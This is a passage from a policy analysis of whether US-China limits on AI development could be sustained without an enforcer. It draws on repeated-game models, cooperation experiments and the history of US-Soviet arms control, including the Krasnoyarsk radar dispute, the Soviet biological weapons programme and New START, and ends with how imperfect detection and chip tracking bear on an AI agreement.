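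Four years is almost certainly too generous for AI. The calculation assumes that a breach brings a one-time gain and leaves the two sides equal afterwards, but a lead in AI may last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a state that raced undetected for six months while its rival stood still would have systems that could complete tasks about three times as long as its rival's could.

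If the cheater keeps part of that lead, the race that follows is less of a punishment. If the cheater expects 1.8 per period from the race instead of 1.0, the threshold for δ rises from 0.32 to 0.5. If it expects 2.5 or more, it does at least as well in the race as under the agreement, so no amount of patience will stop it from cheating.

### If AI ends the game

The most serious objection to applying this theory to AI is that a breach might leave no later period in which the other state could retaliate, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter a state that expects to escape it. Fearon noticed the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state can permanently weaken its opponents.

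Abraham and colleagues built this possibility into a repeated version of their RAND model, in which the two countries choose their pace in each round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect interim earnings and play again. With probability 1 − p, it arrives, the game ends, and the one-shot payoffs apply (A for the first country and B for the second, less c if either was accelerating). The interim earnings are m for each country if both hold back, r for each if both race, and t for a country racing alone.

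Under grim trigger, a cheater has one round to itself. Its better chance of being first is worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is the chance that the cautious country wins anyway. But this advantage counts only if AGI arrives in that very round. If it does not, the other country starts to accelerate too and the odds are even again. The cost c, by contrast, is now unavoidable, because AGI will arrive in the middle of a race whenever it comes. Restraint holds if

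c + (p/(1 − p))(m − r) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(t − r).

The left side is the loss from a breach, and the right side is the gain. The earlier example with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1 was a prisoner's dilemma when played once. Suppose also that mutual restraint yields 0.1 more per round than a mutual race, and racing alone yields 0.2 more.

| p | Average rounds until AGI | Cost of a breach | Gain from a breach | Result |
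|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.64 | Race |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Tipping point |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.40 | 0.56 | Restraint can hold |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.90 | 0.38 | Restraint can hold |

With these numbers, the two countries can sustain restraint if they expect AGI to be more than two rounds away on average. A round is the time needed to detect and answer a breach, so restraint depends on how quickly each side can respond as well as on when they expect AGI. If AGI is two years away on average and each side can respond within six months, AGI is four rounds away and restraint can hold, but if a response takes two years, AGI is only one round away and both countries race.

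The assumed interim earnings are more doubtful. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is far off, the agreement depends mainly on whether m exceeds r. It may not, because racing countries might get useful medicines and software sooner and so earn more. If racing together earned 0.1 more per round than holding back together, restraint would hold only when AGI was between three and six rounds away. Each side would be tempted to sprint for AGI if it were closer than that, and if it were further away, the benefits both gave up by going slowly would add up to more than the agreement was worth.

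One reply to the objection is that restraint itself postpones the last round. Two states that stopped training stronger systems would presumably make AGI less likely to arrive in the next year. The RAND model doesn't capture this effect because it assumes that p, the probability of AGI arriving, is the same whether countries race or hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations.

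This reply is only partly right. Let q be the chance that a cheater reaches AGI before the other side responds. Ignoring interim earnings, restraint holds if c is greater than q(0.5 − x)(A − B), which with the numbers above means q must be below one half. This condition doesn't depend on how long AGI would take under the agreement, as long as it arrives eventually. An agreement that delays AGI by thirty years is still unstable if a secret sprint has a 60 percent chance of succeeding before anyone reacts. Postponement helps if it keeps both states far enough from AGI that a sprint would take many rounds.

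A changing probability also brings back the problem of the last round. If both governments see AGI approaching and expect that in two years a breach will be too likely to succeed for retaliation to deter it, both will expect to race from that date. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the period just before it, because restraint would not be rewarded later, and the same reasoning undermines cooperation in each earlier period. Uncertainty about how close AGI is may therefore help hold an agreement together, although it could equally lead a nervous government to race early.

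### When the game ends in disaster

The RAND model has a winner, but the game could also end in a catastrophe that destroys both sides' future. This possibility changes how the ending affects the incentive to cheat, because a cheater who causes a catastrophe does not escape punishment.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can develop AI at any speed, and suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research.

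If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, and the danger is not too high, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing forever to racing forever. The temptation payoff T doesn't affect this condition, because a cheater never gets to race while the other firm is still pacing. When the danger is very low, the firms race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms could still end up racing even though both prefer pacing.

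In this model, patience favours pacing if the danger grows as capabilities pull further ahead of safety research, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of a race. If the danger does not depend on the size of that gap, patience has no such effect.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that races in secret builds a lead that its rival never closes, so at moderate levels of danger pacing fails once the delay exceeds a certain length. At high levels pacing is stable for any delay, because racing ahead of safety research is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for a firm racing alone. These results are more hopeful than RAND's, but they assume that neither firm can win outright, which a government that expects a decisive victory would not accept.

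Shared danger does not guarantee restraint either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can never restart once they have stopped. If each learns immediately when the other stops, neither pushes the technology past a certain point. If they learn slowly enough, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to notice its stop in time and follow.

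The model also allows for the possibility that the rival is irrational and will never stop. If a firm has little trust in its rival's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. At this middle level, faster detection can make stopping at once unstable, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to go first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

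### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

The discussion so far has covered a single agreement that the two sides either keep or break. Real governments must first choose among many possible agreements, and Fearon argues that the prospect of dealing with each other for a long time makes a deal enforceable but also harder to reach.

In Fearon's model, two states each prefer either of two deals to no deal, but disagree about which is better. Each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in, though both are worse off until they agree. A state has more reason to hold out for better terms if the deal would last for decades than if it would last a week. In one of Fearon's examples, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the average delay is up to a year. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay.

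Fearon reads the early Cold War in this way. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the United States to outlast the Soviet Union. An American government that expects chip controls to widen its lead over China has a similar reason to delay an agreement, and a Chinese government that expects to catch up has a reason to refuse any limit that would preserve the gap.

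How the two sides divide the benefits of mutual restraint also affects whether the agreement will last. Suppose one side receives 2.9 per period and the other 2.1. The first would keep the deal at any δ above 0.14, but the second would need a δ of at least 0.5. A state that bargains for too large a share may therefore leave its partner with too little reason to keep the agreement.

Fearon also warns against judging the importance of cheating by what negotiators argue about, because governments that think no deal could be enforced will not bargain seriously. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, or sign something vague for other political purposes. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi endorsed without defining could be an example of this or an early stage of hard bargaining, and it is too soon to tell which.

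### Evidence from the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory by paying people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round a random draw decides whether the same pair will play again, and the chance of another round serves as δ. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start over. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. (The survey also includes some games of a single round.)

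The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs fairly similar to those in the running example.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue, but mostly once they have played several games. Beginners cooperate about half the time even when the game will almost certainly end after one round, and not much more often when it will probably continue.

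People also cooperate more when the theory says that cooperation can be an equilibrium. By the fifteenth game, 53 percent cooperated in the first round of these games, compared with 17 percent in games where δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, one of the 15 pooled papers, found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. But nearly half of players did not cooperate even in the games where it could be an equilibrium, so the common assumption that players will settle on the best available equilibrium is wrong.

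A stricter test predicts behaviour better. A game passes if grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect. In the running example, this requires a δ of 0.42 instead of 0.32. Among experienced players, 63 percent cooperated in games that passed this test and 20 percent in games that failed it. Cooperation became very common only when players needed very little confidence in their partners, as in the bottom rows of the earlier table on confidence. An agreement that barely satisfies the formula for δ is therefore unlikely to hold.

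Knowing which round is last also affects cooperation, though the evidence is less uniform. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found significantly more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of a fixed length, when the expected length was the same. Another team found no such difference in average contributions to a shared fund, but contributions dropped more sharply in the final round when players knew it was coming.

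Most players used one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had opened by cooperating.

States differ from these players in ways that mostly make cooperation harder. The players knew the payoffs and the chance of another round, and they saw every move their partner made. Governments have to guess at all three. The players also learned by playing the game many times for small sums. Washington and Beijing have experience of other agreements but get no practice rounds with this one, so the first column of the table, where δ makes a difference of only 13 percentage points, may be a better guide to them than the last.

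The payoffs in these experiments also stayed the same from round to round, so nobody could fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a game in which players could fall behind. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round. Unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing the race. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

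Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to analyze these two patterns, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe could harm both countries. Still, these patterns suggest that a state which thinks it has fallen behind may break an agreement even when it knows how dangerous racing is.

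## How US-Soviet arms limits were kept without an enforcer

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, is better evidence than laboratory games of how hostile great powers behave. From 1972 the two countries limited some of the most dangerous weapons ever built, although no court or third country could make either comply. They kept most of the limits most of the time, but the Soviet Union broke one treaty on a huge scale for more than fifteen years.

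### Cooperation between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that potential enemies might cooperate because their military relationship is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (recounted on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Both sides gain if war becomes less likely, less expensive to prepare for, or less destructive when it happens. In the game's terms, M is higher than R even for countries that want to defeat each other.

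Schelling and Halperin regarded arms control as part of military strategy, not an alternative to it. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article in *Operations Research*, points out that arms control might not even reduce the number of weapons. A state could sensibly agree to leave its cities undefended, for example, if that gave its enemy less reason to build more missiles.

The main agreements that followed were these:

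| Agreement | In force | Main limit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–77 | Freeze on missile launchers | Satellites |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two defensive sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Ban on developing, making and stockpiling the weapons | None |
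| SALT II | Never (signed 1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites and inspections |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Satellites, and inspections until 2020 |

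### Missile defence and the view from space

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty required each country to leave nearly all of its territory open to missile attack. It allowed each country two defended sites, which had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not form a regional defence (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

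Fear of a matching build-up was probably the main reason both countries kept this agreement. If one country had built a national missile defence, it would have weakened the other's ability to retaliate. The other would have responded by adding missiles and warheads, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. The first country would then have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

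Small-scale cheating was also nearly worthless, because a few dozen secret interceptors would have made little difference against an enemy with thousands of warheads. The United States shut down its one permitted system, Safeguard, almost as soon as it deployed it in 1975, because it was expensive and ineffective. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, but the Pentagon concluded in 1989 that an attacker could overwhelm its 100 interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*.

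Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which the treaty called "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with this equipment or deliberately conceal weapons, because a side that could count the other's missiles had less reason to assume the worst.

The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two countries could raise complaints in private. The commission could not impose penalties, but it helped the two governments tell misunderstandings from cheating. In 1973 American satellites found what looked like extra missile silos. The Soviet delegation explained that they were underground launch-control posts, and later evidence supported this. In 1975 the Americans complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track missiles in tests, and the activity soon stopped. At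 the end of the 1970s the US government reported that, for every complaint it had raised, either the activity had stopped or later evidence had supported the Soviet explanation.

The ABM Treaty lasted until one side no longer wanted it. In 2002 the United States withdrew, after giving the required six months' notice, to build defences against smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

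### SALT II, a treaty that never took effect

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted. The two countries still observed most of the limits for about seven years. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he decided to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over a limit. The Soviet navy also removed missile tubes from older submarines as newer ones entered service.

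Washington had a practical reason to keep observing the limits. The Soviet Union had active missile production lines, and its largest missile, the SS-18, could probably have carried many more than the ten warheads the treaty allowed. If the limits had collapsed, the Soviet Union might have expanded its arsenal faster than the United States.

But neither side kept to every limit in the treaty. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 missile launchers and bombers and never reduced them to the required 2,250. Reagan also accused it of developing a forbidden type of missile and of encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer constrain American forces, and in November the United States exceeded one of its limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

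Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and no sudden build-up followed. One bomber could not threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, so the Soviet government could safely wait. The lack of ratification seems to have mattered little throughout, as one would expect of an agreement based on reciprocity.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, since a radar deep inside could help guide a national missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

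*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) collects documents showing that both governments privately understood the radar better than they admitted. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the builders had put it in the wrong place to be near transport and save money. That December a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, acknowledged in an internal memo that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviets breached the treaty deliberately, but they did so to save money, not as a step towards a national defence.

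The Soviet government gave way slowly. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took American members of Congress, scientists and journalists to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to stop construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the radar come down. In July 1988 senior Soviet ministers offered to dismantle it if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. They were worried about Reagan's plan for a missile defence based partly in space.

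Washington refused. It declared new nuclear agreements "impossible" while the radar stood and threatened to call it a "material breach", which would have given Washington legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would take the radar down. The next month he publicly admitted "an open violation" and compared the station's size to the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition had begun by May 1990.

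The United States got the radar demolished by withholding the next agreement while leaving the existing one in place. This worked because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, as a second Arms Control Wonk (2019) article explains. A Soviet leader who wanted nothing more from Washington could have kept the radar. The process took about seven years from discovery to demolition. The United States could wait that long because an unfinished radar, with no large force of interceptors to guide, posed little immediate danger.

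### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were good at finding silos and submarines but less good at counting missiles on trucks. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, therefore let each country send inspectors to the other's bases. Inspectors checked the declared numbers, watched missiles being destroyed, visited at short notice and permanently monitored the outside of a missile plant in each country. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

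The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut partly because American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach its territory in about ten minutes. Removing them mattered more to Moscow than keeping its own more numerous missiles in the same class. START I later extended inspections to long-range weapons and required each side to share the signals from its missile tests. Inspections made secret cheating harder but also forced each side to reveal things to its enemy that it would have preferred to hide.

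The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. By then the limit had become less attractive to both countries. President Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries near Russia were acquiring missiles of the kind the treaty banned, and American planners wanted to counter China, which had never joined the treaty and had hundreds of these missiles. Washington had less leverage than in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because Moscow was less eager for another treaty than Gorbachev had been.

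### The ban with no way to check

The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing in 1972. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

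None of the pressures that kept the two countries within the nuclear limits worked for the Biological Weapons Convention. A laboratory making vaccines looks much like one growing weapons, so satellites were of little use, and the convention provided no inspectors. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Moscow also did not need to fear a matching build-up. Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because the United States had little use for them when it had nuclear weapons. Washington publicly raised suspicions of Soviet violations from 1980 but did not restart its own programme.

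American compliance did not reassure the Soviet side. Its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were continuing in secret, and without inspections they had no good way to find out.

### New START and what remains of its limits

Inspections under New START, the last of the nuclear treaties, ended before its limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, but Russia suspended its participation on 21 February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Drozdenko (2026) argues in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* that Russia was trying to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States withheld in return the data and notifications that Russia had stopped providing,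 and it also kept to the limits.

The New START limits seem to have held for three years without inspections, although Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to an assessment that the Federation of American Scientists quotes in *The Aftermath*. Each country has spare warheads that it could load onto its existing missiles, so each could expect the other to respond to a large increase. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia might load its spare warheads faster if the United States began loading its own.

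In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then promised to respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Officials from the two countries reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which Washington never confirmed. The United States has made no promise to match Russia's conditional one.

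Pressure to expand nuclear arsenals is growing. China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Kyle Balzer of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not commit to limits. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

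Two days later, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis proposed a modest replacement in *The 700 Club* (2026). Each of the three presidents would pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did. The last figures that Washington and Moscow exchanged, from September 2022, were 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it has loaded every launcher. Satellites can count these weapons, so the pledge would need no inspectors. It would not limit warheads, though, and Lewis presents it mainly as a way to gain time for talks.

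### Whether the treaties asked for much

All three countries could accept Lewis's limit at once because none would have to cut anything. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) see the same weakness in most successful treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, they argue that states usually comply because they choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after its rehearsal time is cut. The orchestra may not have needed the extra rehearsal, or it may have switched to easier music.

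Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. In their model, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits as a treaty becomes deeper. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement, and both value the next period at 95 percent of the present one. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

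Parts of the nuclear record fit this argument well. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both countries later added thousands of warheads. The United States gave up most missile defence in the 1970s and then closed the one site it was allowed to keep.

The INF Treaty is harder to dismiss, because it led the two countries to destroy an entire class of modern missiles. Downs and colleagues could reply that it had much stronger verification than earlier treaties, which supports their view that deeper cooperation needs better enforcement. The Soviet Union was also short of money and eager for better relations, so it might have cut some of these missiles without a treaty, though probably not all of them.

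A more general reply is that what a state would do without a treaty depends on what it expects the other side to do. In a coordination game, two states may race only because they distrust each other, so an agreement that creates enough trust would greatly change their behaviour without any need for punishment. Downs and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma, which rules this possibility out. The ABM Treaty may have worked by creating such trust, because each side might otherwise have built defences for fear that the other would, but there is no way to test this.

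The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, and others whom Downs and colleagues criticise, think that most breaches come from vague wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances. They recommend consultation and openness over punishment, and argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions. The early work of the Standing Consultative Commission supports their view. The case of the Krasnoyarsk radar supports it less, because the Soviet Union gave up the radar several years after its discovery, and only when it stood to lose a treaty it wanted. The Soviet biological programme was deliberate deception, and consultation would not have ended it.

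The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging for shallow AI agreements than for deep ones. Washington and Beijing would probably keep a promise not to do something neither wants to do, such as letting AI decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons. A cap that stopped one of them from training a model it badly wanted would be much deeper and harder to sustain.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

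Some of the conditions that helped sustain US-Soviet arms limits would also support a US-China AI agreement. The two countries are far ahead of the rest in AI, each can see that the other would probably respond to a breach, and advanced AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide. But four other conditions that helped Washington and Moscow are weaker or missing.

**Secure retaliation.** By the 1970s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, so another bomber or an illegal radar would not have changed the outcome of a war. This made false alarms less frightening and gave both governments time to argue. AI has no obvious level beyond which more capability stops mattering. But if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a breach of an AI agreement would still not threaten either country's survival.

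The arms limits applied to objects that each side could count. A missile silo has one main purpose, and a limit of 700 missiles and bombers means much the same in both countries. Inspectors could count AI chips too, but the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Better algorithms can also produce a stronger model without more chips, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it. Data centres are visible, as silos are, but the work inside them is hard to identify from outside, as it was in Soviet pharmaceutical laboratories.

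Slow production helped keep US-Soviet arms limits in place. A missile submarine takes years to build, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished four years after the Americans found it. Large data centres also take time to build, but a state that already has one could break a limit on training within months. The radar dispute lasted seven years. No government could wait that long for a rival to admit breaking an AI agreement, because at the rate METR estimates, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would double more than twenty times in that period.

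Governments were the only customers for missiles and could cancel orders when they signed a treaty. Private companies build the leading American AI models and earn money from them, so Washington would have to restrain its own industry to keep a promise, and would face lobbying and lawsuits. The Chinese government has more control over its companies, but AI is commercially valuable there too. Limiting missiles, which earned nothing, saved both governments money, whereas limiting AI would cost both countries income. Fear of the technology would therefore have to provide some of the motivation for limits that the expense of weapons provided in the Cold War.

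State control also makes an agreement harder to enforce, because a government can keep its own programme secret. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons work for well over a decade, until a scientist left the country. Employees of private AI companies change jobs, talk to reporters and publish open letters, so a large project would be harder to hide in the United States than in China. Beijing would therefore be more likely than Washington to catch the other side breaking an agreement.

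## Keeping an agreement when cheating is hard to see

Even the side that is better at detecting cheating would make mistakes. A government can miss a real breach, or it can get a false alarm, which is a sign of cheating when the other side has complied. Missed breaches go unpunished, which weakens the threat of retaliation, and false alarms can end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### Why an innocent party gets punished

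The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Their model describes firms that have agreed to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if someone cheats, but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they abandon the limits and compete for a while.

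In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so each price war follows weak demand and punishes firms that did nothing wrong. The firms still have to fight it, because otherwise any of them could overproduce and blame the low price on weak demand.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti generalised the theory in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990). In any such game, the prospect of lower future payoffs after suspicious signals deters cheating, because cheating makes those signals more likely. Honest players sometimes produce the same signals, so they sometimes suffer the same losses. If Washington dismissed every suspicious sign as a probable mistake, Beijing could cheat and expect to be excused.

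### How reliable the evidence must be

Suppose that in each period both governments see the same signal, such as a joint inspection report. The signal raises an alarm with probability α if both have complied and β if one has cheated. After the first alarm, both race forever.

Let V be the average payoff per period from keeping the agreement. The present period has a weight of 1 − δ and yields M. Afterwards the agreement either continues or gives way to a race:

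V = (1 − δ)M + δ[(1 − α)V + αR]

A state that cheats once gets T now but faces a higher chance of an alarm, so its payoff is:

(1 − δ)T + δ[(1 − β)V + βR]

Restraint holds if V is at least as large as the cheater's payoff. Solving the first equation for V and substituting the result gives:

(T − M)(1 − δ(1 − α)) ≤ δ(β − α)(M − R)

If an alarm were equally likely whether or not a state cheated, the right side would be zero, and no amount of patience would sustain restraint. With perfect evidence (α = 0 and β = 1), the condition becomes the earlier one, δ ≥ (T − M)/(T − R).

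In the running example, if δ is 0.9 and α is 0.05, the left side is about 0.10. If the chance of detecting a breach is 50 percent, the right side is 0.61 and restraint holds. If that chance is only 10 percent, the right side is 0.07 and each state does better by cheating. Even when restraint holds, a false alarm ends the agreement after 20 periods on average, which reduces its value from 2.5 to about 2.03 per period.

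| False alarms per period | Detection needed | Average life of the agreement | Value per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | No limit | 2.50 |
| 1% | 7% | 100 periods | 2.38 |
| 5% | 13% | 20 periods | 2.03 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 periods | 1.79 |
| 20% | 35% | 5 periods | 1.54 |

The detection rates in the table are low partly because they assume that a cheater keeps no lead once the race begins. If the cheater keeps enough of a lead to get 1.8 per period in the race, as in the earlier example, while a state that complied still gets 1.0, the minimum detection rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate rises from 13 percent to 55 percent. The higher figure is probably the better guide for AI.

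Each side's detection rate also matters separately. If China would catch half of American breaches but the United States would catch only a tenth of Chinese ones, China would gain by cheating, and the United States would have no reason to sign.

A government can catch more cheating by running more checks, but the false alarms add up. Twenty independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, would produce at least one false alarm in 18 percent of periods. It therefore makes sense to follow an alarm with a closer look before responding. If the twenty checks together caught 95 percent of breaches, and a follow-up inspection confirmed 80 percent of real breaches and 5 percent of false alarms, the combined detection rate would be 76 percent and the combined false-alarm rate under 1 percent. The agreement would then last about 110 periods on average. (Shorter punishments would also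 reduce the cost of false alarms, as the next section explains.)

### When the two sides see different evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that both governments see the same signal. In practice, much of the evidence would be private. Washington might have satellite images and a spy's report, and Beijing would not know what either showed.

Evidence of a breach may not deter cheating if only one side can see it. Suppose Beijing expects Washington to comply but then sees signs of a breach. Since it expected compliance, it should conclude that the signs are probably a false alarm. It also knows that Washington has not seen them and will probably go on holding back. If Beijing raced in response, Washington would see an unprovoked breach. Beijing therefore does better to ignore its own evidence, but if Washington can predict this, it can cheat safely.

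The two sides would also rarely see a false alarm in the same period. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm per period, only one side sees an alarm in 97 percent of the periods with a false alarm. If either side's alarm were enough to end the agreement, it would last about 10 periods on average, compared with 20 if only one side's alarms counted.

One solution is to share the evidence. Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) that players who regularly tell each other what they observe can often restore cooperation, provided that neither gains by lying. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Standing Consultative Commission, where American delegates raised the suspected missile silos of 1973 and heard the Soviet explanation.

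But a government may be unwilling to present its best evidence. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites research on the "disclosure dilemma," in which a state that reveals how it caught one breach may be unable to catch the next. A joint inspection avoids the dilemma because both sides learn the result the same way.

### What each side can see from outside

The United States and China can already learn a good deal about each other's chips without cooperating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

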